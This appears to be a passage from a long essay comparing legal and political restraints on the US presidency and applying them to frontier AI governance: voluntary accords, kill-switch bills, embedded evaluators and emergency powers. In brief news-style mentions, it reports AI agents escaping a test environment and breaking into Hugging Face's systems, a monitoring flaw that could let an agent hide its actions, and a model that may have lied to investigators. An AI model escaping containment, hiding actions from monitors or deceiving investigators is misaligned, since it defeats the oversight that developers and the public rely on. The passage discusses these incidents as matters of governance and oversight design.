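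Pildes adds a more mundane reason for presidents to follow the law. In an organisation as large as the executive branch, officials need to know who may do what, and they use law to settle this. A president who treated legal authority as optional would find it harder to get the departments to work together.

The argument depends on how heavily a president is penalized for breaking the law, and that penalty can shrink. Leiter (2025), in *Trump is the Holmesian “Bad Man” on steroids*, describes a president who breaks the law whenever a penalty is unlikely or worth accepting. Leiter's example is the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had funded and which Trump shut down with Elon Musk's help. Pildes's calculating president would also break the law if the penalty were small enough, so Leiter's account doesn't refute Pildes. But it does show that the theory offers little reassurance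 when the president's party controls Congress and many of his supporters are pleased with the breach.

The Supreme Court weakened the legal deterrent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling created "a law-free zone around the President". Lawfare discusses a reply from Vermeule, who suggested that such critics have in mind a "bad-man" president, one oblivious to every norm and expectation that isn't backed by law. If politics restrains presidents well, removing the threat of prosecution matters less. That argument is fair for most past presidents, but it's weaker if Leiter is right about the present one.

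Bradley and Morrison note that Schauer himself suggests voters reward obedience to law for its own sake much less than people commonly suppose. If so, the president Pildes describes would lose political support mostly because of unpopular policies, and breaking the law would add little to that loss.

### Watchers inside and outside the government

During George W. Bush's first term, Jack Goldsmith ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. His book *Power and Constraint* (2012) is about the people who watched the presidency after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He calls this arrangement, in which many people watch one, a "synopticon", a play on Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard could watch every inmate.

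Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, reviews Goldsmith's evidence in detail. More than 100 executive officials, about ten of them lawyers, typically weigh in before the government can start a covert action. Military lawyers can veto a proposed target at many points. Congress has placed internal investigators, called inspectors general, across the national security agencies, and they can demand any record in their agency and refer crimes to prosecutors. People outside the government also do some of the monitoring. A Pakistani newspaper printed the tail number of a suspicious plane, and after blogs spread the story, people traced the plane to a Massachusetts firm that was a front for the CIA.

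Posner and Vermeule expect many overseers to do worse than a few, since each can leave the work to the others. Goldsmith found that overseers often prompted one another to act. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, sued over detention at Guantánamo when few people sympathised with the detainees. Then someone leaked the photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that detainees could challenge their detention. The lawsuits forced the government to release documents, which advocates turned into reports, and more officials began to leak. In 2005 a Congress controlled by Bush's party passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which limited how the government could interrogate prisoners.

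Politics alone could still explain this history, so Mortenson looks for cases in which officials obeyed a law that conflicted with what the government wanted. The best of these is the aftermath of the 2005 act. Bush signed it with a statement that he would apply it consistently with his powers as commander in chief, which left room for the CIA to continue its interrogation programme. The CIA stopped the programme anyway. It wanted new legal assurances before it would resume, and it never got them. The Justice Department had approved the methods in memos written a few months before the act, but the agency didn't think they were enough. Goldsmith says law and accountability had frightened the agency's officers.

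The White House clearly wanted something else, and the new statute changed the outcome. But the CIA officers who stopped were not the people who wanted the programme. An inspector general's investigation had referred cases for prosecution, and the officers had much more to fear from a court than the president did. Law restrained Bush through subordinates who would not take a personal risk for him. The threat of prosecution was enough to stop them, even though the government ultimately prosecuted nobody for the administration's coercive interrogations.

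Fear can't explain everything in Mortenson's account. Goldsmith spent months at the Justice Department looking for a lawful basis for a counterterrorism programme that he thought important, but he couldn't find one. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, told him that the blood of a hundred thousand people would be on his hands after the next attack. Goldsmith also shared the administration's aims, so he had strong reasons to approve the programme. This is good evidence against the claim that a clever lawyer can make the law permit anything.

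The figures on Guantánamo are harder to interpret. Posner and Vermeule observe that court orders accounted for less than 4 percent of releases. Mortenson replies that by late 2013 detainees had won 32 rulings and lost 27, and that the government had released hundreds of others without a court order. A count of court orders doesn't show whether the government released them because it expected to lose in court or for diplomatic and political reasons that would have applied anyway.

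Goldsmith relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked inside the system, who may remember the times the lawyers won better than the times nobody consulted them. Government lawyers also wrote the memos that authorised the interrogations. The watchers' record is therefore uneven, but Mortenson's claim still holds because it requires only that some lawyers stop some actions.

### Law where no court will rule

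American courts avoid many of the largest questions about presidential power. Judges usually hold that members of Congress have no standing to sue over a war that Congress did not authorise, or call the matter a "political question" for the other branches to settle. Bradley and Morrison ask how law could restrain a president in such cases. Much of that law is unwritten and consists of what earlier presidents did and earlier Congresses accepted.

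Their first answer is that officials absorb legal norms and act on them without a judge. The executive branch employs thousands of lawyers with similar training, many of whom stay on when presidents change. Bradley and Morrison's example is a 2004 confrontation over a secret warrantless surveillance programme. The attorney general, his deputy and Goldsmith, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, refused to certify that the programme was legal unless the White House changed it. Bush told the deputy, James Comey, "I decide what the law is for the executive branch." Comey agreed, but said he still decided what the Justice Department could certify. When the White House threatened to go ahead regardless, the department's leaders and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, and the White House accepted the changes.

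The officials threatened to resign because they thought the programme was illegal, not because it was unpopular, since the public didn't know it existed. Posner and Vermeule could reasonably claim this episode as an example of political constraint, because mass resignations in an election year would have been a disaster for Bush. But the officials' legal judgment created that political threat.

Congress can also defend a legal rule without going to court. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents make many international agreements with ordinary majorities in both houses instead. Senators of both parties have insisted on the two-thirds vote for arms control. In 1997 President Clinton dropped a plan to seek only ordinary majorities for changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. In 2002 President Bush was vague about how he would handle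 a nuclear agreement with Russia until the leading Democrat and the leading Republican on the Senate's foreign relations committee wrote to him. He then submitted it as a treaty, and the Senate approved it 95 to 0. The unanimous vote suggests that Bush gave up little by following the rule, so Clinton's decision is better evidence that the rule restrains presidents.

The last mechanism is legal argument. Presidents almost never say they are breaking the law. They publish reasons why they aren't, and their opponents can hold them to those reasons later. The social theorist Jon Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Legal argument restrains a president only if some arguments are too weak to use, and Bradley and Morrison concede that arguments once thought absurd can become respectable. They make no claim about how strong this restraint is.

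A favourable opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel is useful to a president because people believe that the office sometimes refuses. If it approved everything, its approval would not help the president, so a president who wants useful approvals has to accept occasional refusals. This is a neat answer to Posner's view that the office exists to help presidents do what they want.

### A rule as a signal to resist together

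In all these cases someone has to object, and people are more willing to object if they expect others to join them. The political scientist Barry Weingast built a theory of the rule of law on this problem in 1997. In a simple version of his model, a ruler breaks a limit, and each of two groups of citizens stands to lose 4 points. A group that resists loses 1 point by doing so. If both groups resist, the ruler backs down and each group loses only that 1 point. If one group resists alone, it fails and loses 5.

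| | Group B resists | Group B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A resists** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −5, B: −4 |
| **Group A stays quiet** | A: −4, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If A expects B to resist, A loses 1 by resisting and 4 by staying quiet, so it resists. If A expects B to stay quiet, it loses 5 by resisting and 4 by staying quiet, so it stays quiet. The same goes for B. Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning neither group can do better by changing course alone: both resist, or both stay quiet. Both groups prefer the outcome where they resist, but they can remain stuck staying quiet because neither trusts the other to move.

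If A thinks B will resist with probability *p*, resisting gives A an expected result of −*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 5. That is better than −4 when *p* is above one quarter, which is how much trust A needs in B.

A clear written rule helps push *p* above that line. Without one, A may be certain that the ruler has gone too far but not know whether B agrees. If A puts the chance that B will agree and act at 20 percent, resisting has an expected result of −4.2, and A stays quiet. If the constitution plainly forbids what the ruler did, and A knows that B has read the same words, A might put the chance at 90 percent. The expected result of resisting is then −1.4, and A resists. The rule leaves the payoffs unchanged but gives each group a reason to expect the other to act. A ruler who can foresee this won't break the limit, so a rule that works well may never produce visible resistance.

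The rule matters here because it is specific and public. A promise without legal force can also be specific and public, as the auditor deadline in the September 2026 accord is.

Resistance is harder to secure if the ruler treats the groups differently. Suppose A still loses 4 from the violation but B gains 2. B gets that 2 if it stays quiet and loses 1 if it helps A, so helping is worse by 3. B might still help if it fears that a later ruler will do the same to it. If B would lose 4 from that later violation, helping A is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the violation by more than three quarters. Few partisans are likely to believe that helping the other side today will protect them that much. A clear rule doesn't solve this problem, because B has reason to stay quiet even when it knows the ruler has broken the rule.

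### Whether this is only politics under another name

Posner and Vermeule can accept most of the game. They have described legal precedents as focal points, patterns that people use to coordinate, and they think such patterns have no authority beyond that. If a rule works only when people rally to it, they can say that the rallying restrains the executive, rather than the rule.

Mortenson thinks this defence makes their theory trivial. If "politics" includes people who resist because an act is illegal, then nobody disagrees, because everyone already accepted that law works through people acting on it. The dispute is worth having only if the effects of law can be told apart from those of politics. The obvious test is whether people react differently to the same conduct when its legal status changes, which would show that the law made a difference.

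Real events rarely provide such a clean test. Mortenson tentatively suggests that one came in 2013, when the public reacted more mildly to newly revealed surveillance programmes that seemed more plausibly legal than Bush's had been. But party explains the polls he cites at least as well as legality does. The share of Democrats who approved rose from 37 percent under Bush to 64 percent under Obama, while among Republicans it fell from 75 to 52 percent. Each party's supporters were more tolerant of surveillance by their own president, much as B is in the second version of the game.

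The CIA's retreat in 2005 passes the test better. The White House still wanted the same methods after the Detainee Treatment Act as before, but the agency stopped using them once the statute was in force. Politics explains why Congress passed the act, but it doesn't easily explain why the agency followed the statute rather than the president's wishes.

A more practical objection is that a president can replace the people who say no. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, calls the lawyers in the White House counsel's office "superloyalists" with every incentive to tell the president that he may do as he likes. Bradley and Morrison think this is unfair to the executive's lawyers as a whole, but they agree that politics pervades much of that office's work. A president can also choose which lawyers to follow. During the 2011 bombing of Libya, Obama passed the 60-day limit that the War Powers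 Resolution sets for hostilities without Congress's approval. He went against some of his own legal advisers and relied on the State Department's legal adviser, who testified that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities".

Presidents can replace officials more easily now than when Goldsmith wrote. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the notice required by statute. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, since Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. After the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the president's power to fire officials, statutes give much weaker job protection to the people on whom the synopticon depends. Officials can still resign in protest, as Comey and Goldsmith were ready to do, but that prospect deters only a president who would find them hard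 to replace or embarrassing to lose.

### Court orders in 2025 and 2026

Obedience to courts ought to be the easiest case for defenders of law, because a court order names the parties and specifies what they must do, which makes a breach easy to recognize. The Bush administration quickly accepted a 2006 Supreme Court ruling that gave al Qaeda detainees protection under the Geneva Conventions, although it had argued the opposite. *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* describes how the idea that the Supreme Court has the last word on the Constitution has largely displaced its old rival, departmentalism, the view that each branch may interpret the Constitution for itself. Vermeule's proposal that Trump ignore certain lower-court rulings would partly revive departmentalism.

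The second Trump administration has tested this habit of obedience. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* examined more than 160 lawsuits in which a judge had issued a substantive ruling, and found that opponents or judges had accused the administration of flouting the courts in about a third of them. Vermeule wrote ten days later that real violations were hard to find. Both could be right, because the *Post* counted accusations rather than proven violations. Much of the alleged misconduct was delay, incomplete answers and new pretexts for a policy that a judge had blocked, and the administration generally maintained that it was complying.

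The coordination game suggests why an administration might prefer selective compliance to open defiance. A president who announced that he would disobey the Supreme Court would give every opponent the same signal at the same time. An agency that says it is complying, but misses some deadlines, leaves opponents arguing about whether it has disobeyed. The government gets much of the benefit of disobedience with less political damage.

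In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, listed 96 court orders issued that month that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated, across 74 cases. These were a court's findings rather than complaints by the losing side. They came from one district during an unusually large immigration operation, so they can't be generalized to the whole government, but they make it hard to argue that violations were rare everywhere.

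Schiltz had also ordered the acting head of ICE to appear in person and explain why he should not be held in contempt for failing to obey an order about one detainee. ICE released the detainee, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. As with the CIA in 2005, the law was effective once a particular official, rather than the government in general, faced possible legal consequences. But securing compliance in that one case took a chief judge's personal attention, and there were 73 others on his list.

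## What each side recommends for frontier AI

People who draft AI policy seldom cite Posner and Vermeule or Huq, but their recommendations depend on who or what they expect to stop a company or an official from breaking a promise. Some trust reputation and want voluntary pledges, while others want statutes with fines. Many want the law to make companies publish what they do so that outsiders can react. Some worry most about the government itself and want to spread its power over AI among several institutions.

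### Voluntary commitments backed by reputation

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 relies on reputation alone. Its signatories agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an external auditor. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

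The best argument for this approach is speed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had agreements with four outside assessors seven weeks after the signing. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Voluntary terms are also easy to update. If a new training method makes last year's safety test useless, the people who understand the method can replace the test at once.

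Rivalry may push companies to accept oversight. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (freesystems, 2026), a newsletter essay by a political economist, argues that the first company to accept credible outside oversight makes refusal embarrassing for the others. A company that fears acting alone can promise to accept review once competitors it names do so. Something like this happened in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

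The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They can't have expected refusing to hurt them much. A company that signs can also withdraw without anyone's permission, and the only penalty is whatever goodwill it loses with observers. freesystems calls documents that a company writes, interprets and can rewrite at will "memos". LawAI (2026) reports that after the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, concluded that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

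### Binding statutes with penalties

A statute binds a company's current chief executive, the next one, and the company's competitors. A developer willing to slow down if its rivals did has reason to welcome a law that slows them all. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for frontier AI, and the top three developers have all proposed designs for a federal version, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

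The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, is one of the stricter proposals. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for defying a shutdown order, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

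How severe that fine is depends on the company's revenue. The bill generally covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the systems in question. A company at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the ordinary fine could exceed its daily revenue. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the same fine would be 1.5 percent of daily revenue, and even the penalty for defying a shutdown would be about 15 percent. A flat fine therefore deters the largest companies least, although they have the most to gain from a breach.

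Drafting the law is hard too. The bill's sponsors cited the breach at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test, but the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical breach would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

Technical thresholds go out of date. An earlier California bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation when answering a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan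 (2025) therefore recommend regulating companies instead of models, for instance all those whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. A company would find it harder to avoid a spending threshold by changing how it trains its models.

Timing also raises a commitment problem, because opponents of regulation say it is too early and supporters don't believe opponents will ever agree that the time has come. LawAI describes a possible trade, in which Congress passes the law now but it takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In LawAI's example, an automated system would first have to classify models with error rates of at most 1 percent, for no more than $10,000 per model. LawAI acknowledges a flaw in the example, which leaves that finding to the commerce secretary but doesn't force the secretary to make it. The promise to regulate later would then depend on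 an official who may not want to regulate.

An administration can't repeal a federal statute alone, but it can decline to enforce one it dislikes. State laws are more vulnerable because Congress can override them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, combines disclosure, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power. It would displace state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. No American statute binds a developer in a country that doesn't cooperate. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that governments would struggle to verify limits on AI development abroad and have selfish reasons to evade them, and it recommends only modest transparency and accountability.

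### Trust but verify

"Trust but verify" is a compromise between the two approaches. The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared before the state passed SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out that law. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. They lack the evidence to choose well, and the companies have most of it.

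The law leaves each company to design its own risk management, since the company has the expertise, but requires it to disclose the design and the evidence behind it. The law also gives public bodies the power to check the company's claims. What these bodies learn, including from reports of serious incidents, informs the next round of rules. The state needs to know whether the company has a safety policy, whether it follows the policy and whether the evidence for the policy is true, but does not need to know in advance what a good policy looks like.

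This approach needs legal and political constraint to work together, much as Huq describes. The law punishes silence and false statements, so if a company honestly publishes a weak policy, most of the pressure to improve it has to come from readers such as customers, journalists, staff and legislators.

Verification is the weakest part so far. The California report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", and cited tobacco companies as an example of an industry that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. It recommended disclosure on matters including cybersecurity and pre-release testing, and treated third-party risk assessment as essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*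 (2025) objects that without a robust requirement for third-party assessment, the state may be able to enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Another question is who should choose the overseers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses. Ball has argued for a similar scheme. Private firms may understand the technology better than an agency would, but a developer could look for a lenient one. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose their regulators.

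The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had this problem in an extreme form. OpenAI funded it, and the investigators used an OpenAI model closely related to one that had taken part in the breach. TNW (2026) reports that they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. The European Union relies on a standing panel of 60 appointed experts, who can activate the European Commission's investigative powers by issuing an alert.

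Few qualified people are available. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined a California state agency, and Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

### Dispersed power

All of these proposals assume a government that wants to oversee AI competently. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* assumes the opposite and argues that AI policy should keep working when the executive branch fails or becomes the threat, just as an aircraft can land after losing an engine.

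One of its examples is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress. Most existing protections cover employees who report a violation of law, but an engineer may see a model show a dangerous ability without seeing anyone break the law. The bill would also protect employees who warn of specific and substantial dangers. An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A hostile department could still hastily reject the complaint just before the deadline, but it would have to take a position on the record.

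The essay also recommends lending experts to state attorneys general and giving Congress its own technical advisers, which it had from 1972 until it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Posner and Vermeule argue that legal checks are weak partly because overseers know too little and depend on the executive for what they do know. These proposals address both problems.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht recommends giving civilian agencies, Congress and private evaluators some of the authority over AI before more of it collects in the security agencies. He argues that each incident gives officials a fair reason to demand a say over who may release or host a model, and that they keep part of this new control even after critics force a partial retreat. Once the evidence is classified, outsiders can't argue about the next decision. Leicht doesn't expect to stop this process, because the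 security risks are real. He would accept an imperfect statute now, since Congress tends to hand the executive even more power when it legislates in a panic.

An administration would find this arrangement the hardest to undo because it would have to defeat several institutions with different leaders. Asterisk's essay admits that the same feature would slow a good administration, and that some states will make bad rules. Leicht concedes that none of his measures would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

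### Independent safety units inside companies

A proposal in Lawfare would apply the same idea within a company by modeling an existing safety team, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Team, on the Federal Reserve. The Fed funds itself with interest on government securities, so Congress can't cut off its money. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only for cause. A safety team with its own budget and similar job security could report that a model was unsafe without fearing for its funding or its members' jobs.

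Companies have tried weaker versions. In 2024, OpenAI set up a safety committee that it presented as independent, but all the members also sat on its board, and heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how it could be independent. Anthropic has gone further with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust has appointed a majority of the directors, according to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*.

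The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened job protection for federal officials, but it doesn't prevent a private company from giving such protection to its own safety staff. However, whoever grants the protection can usually withdraw it, so freesystems proposes a contract with people outside the company. An external board of five to seven members would see safety evaluations and internal deliberations, and could delay a release by 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. If the company could not dismiss the board or rewrite the contract alone, breaking the promise would mean a lawsuit as well as bad publicity. No frontier developer has accepted such a board, and a 90-day delay would be a far greater sacrifice than the week that Anthropic gave up in 2025.

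### Outside assessors with access to the company

Companies have been more willing to let outsiders examine their models than make decisions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their best internal models for a joint report in early 2026, but each developer approved what non-public information of its own METR could disclose. Later arrangements placed evaluators inside the company.

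CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the details of the first, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives those of the second. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of the third.

| | Access | The company's control over publication | What evaluators may disclose about redactions |
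|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One researcher from each, for three weeks, accompanied on site | Only a broad summary could appear, after redactions | Nothing on their own authority |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six staff with office space, company hardware and access close to that of internal risk teams | No veto, but narrow redactions | They may dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what it hides |
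| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | A team of six, for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | They may explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

The summer pilot showed the value of access, as the two researchers found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched the flaws in the safeguards it had in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

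METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the three, though customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic doesn't give every reviewer these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report a refusal to confirm, which gives OpenAI some reason not to stay silent. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*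 (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Critics compared this with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. thezvi welcomes the work but sees a more basic gap, since none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

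In Posner and Vermeule's terms, inviting an evaluator who can publish bad news is a costly signal. The signal weakens as the company gains control over what the evaluator sees and publishes, because a company with something to hide could then send the same signal at little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, who need to stay on good terms with them to be invited back. Either company could narrow or end its programme with no penalty except the public reaction. OpenAI narrowed its promise within about two months. The visible consequence was criticism from researchers and former staff, but California sued the company over its safety record in the same week, so the effect of any one pressure is hard to isolate.

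### Temporary powers to restrict a model

An assessor can warn that a model is dangerous but can't keep it off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive discloses its actions and the developer can challenge them in court. The proposal might also let Congress override the restriction. It responds to the administration's actions in June 2026, when it used an export-control letter to restrict Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The Cato Institute complains that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough.

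Each safeguard helps only if it works quickly. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If a court took four months to rule for the developer, the decision would uphold the legal principle but come too late to protect the product. A congressional override is weaker still if the president can veto it. Congress could shift the burden to officials by making every restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless they persuade Congress to vote for an extension.

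### What the Constitution lets a regulator do

A government that wants to license AI models also faces legal limits. Mark and Scher (2025) describe these limits in *Governing AI R&D*, and their account is more persuasive because they support requiring approval before a company releases a dangerous model.

The First Amendment may protect parts of an AI system as speech. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, the courts treated code that a researcher wrote and discussed with colleagues as expression, but not the machine-readable version that only instructs a computer. Although the case isn't binding precedent, Mark and Scher infer from it that the algorithms used to train a model probably count as speech, because engineers read and debate them, but that the model's weights, the trillions of numbers that training produces, probably don't. They also expect courts to protect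 text that people write with a model's help.

A court that found that a licensing scheme restricts speech could still uphold it as an administrative prior restraint. The scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A court might waive these safeguards for rules that apply regardless of content. Rules aimed at particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack.

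Secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it did persuade a trial judge to block a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

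A regulator also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission in a statute to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no such permission for general control over AI models. Biden's 2023 order invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president secure supplies for national defence, but they think a court would probably not read the Act as a power to keep software off the market.

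Even with a statute, ordinary rulemaking is slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment commonly takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take up to 90 more. Together these steps could take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments, and a complex rule may need 180 days of comment alone. Congress could exempt an AI agency from much of this process, and Mark and Scher think it should at least waive the White House review.

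These limits apply most clearly when a government acts formally. If an official phones a company and asks it to wait, there is no rule for a court to strike down. Leicht observes that developers have complied with such requests, partly because they fear what the administration would do if they refused and partly because the risks alarm them too. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon in a separate dispute, but a court can enforce the four licensing safeguards only if a developer brings a case, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to bring one.

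## Whether legal rules fail in emergencies

Many proposals for AI would let officials act quickly in a crisis, which is when sceptics most expect legal rules to fail. Their argument goes back to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist from whom Posner and Vermeule borrowed. In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a situation in which ordinary rules stop applying. Legislators can't describe that situation in advance, because emergencies are by nature unforeseen. As Criddle (2010) explains in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, Schmitt concluded that the sovereign must be free to decide both whether an extreme emergency exists and how to respond.

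A constitution can still name the official who will act and set out a procedure. But someone with enough power can evade or discard that procedure, so no rule can settle in advance who will actually decide once the rules no longer apply. For example, the Weimar constitution let Germany's president rule by decree in an emergency and let parliament cancel the decrees. In July 1930, parliament cancelled a set of budget decrees, and President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and reissued them.

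### Black holes and grey holes

Vermeule applied Schmitt's claim to American agencies in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009). He argued that the Administrative Procedure Act leaves two kinds of gap. One is the legal black hole, where the law exempts the executive from review altogether. For instance, the Act does not cover military authority exercised in the field in time of war. Vermeule also found that courts sometimes treat other conduct as exempt without analysing whether an exception applies.

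In a grey hole, a judge reviews the decision, but under a standard so flexible that the government is almost certain to win. Vermeule calls phrases such as "arbitrary and capricious" adjustable parameters, which judges can "dial up or dial down". In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court considered rules that took away the licences of foreign pilots whom the government judged to be security risks. The agencies had skipped public comment, for which they needed "good cause". The court accepted their reasons, although they issued the rules in January 2003, 16 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and arguably had time to take comments.

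Vermeule thinks judges do this because they believe the executive knows more than they do and that the gap widens in a crisis. Even a judge who distrusts the government may fear the harm a mistaken ruling or delay could cause. Vermeule therefore calls vigorous review in an emergency logically possible but "institutionally impossible". He doesn't object to the holes and dismisses the hope of closing them as a fantasy.

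His argument is narrower than its title suggests. *From Executive to Administration* (2008) notes that he confines it to national security and leaves out economic emergencies and natural disasters, although he takes some of his examples from environmental rules. Even within national security, the holes may be shrinking. Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, finds that courts have narrowed the Act's exception for foreign affairs and become less willing to defer on security matters. But many of the government's instruments in this area remain classified, and courts can't review orders that nobody outside the government knows about.

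Rules can fail in an emergency in at least three ways. The government may openly suspend a rule, as Lincoln did with habeas corpus. It may stretch a rule by reading it to permit something it was meant to prevent. Or the rule may keep its usual meaning while nobody enforces it, perhaps because those who could enforce it are slow to act or happy with the result. Black holes are suspensions written into the law beforehand, and grey holes are stretched rules. Vermeule says less about non-enforcement, which needs a different remedy because a clearer rule doesn't help if nobody will apply it.

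### Keeping the law, breaking it openly, or letting powers lapse

David Dyzenhaus, a law professor at Toronto, argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that legality can and should govern emergencies. He accepts that legislators can't foresee the details, but he holds that law contains principles as well as detailed rules. For example, officials must give reasons for what they do to a person, and the person must have a chance to answer. Judges can apply these principles to events that nobody predicted.

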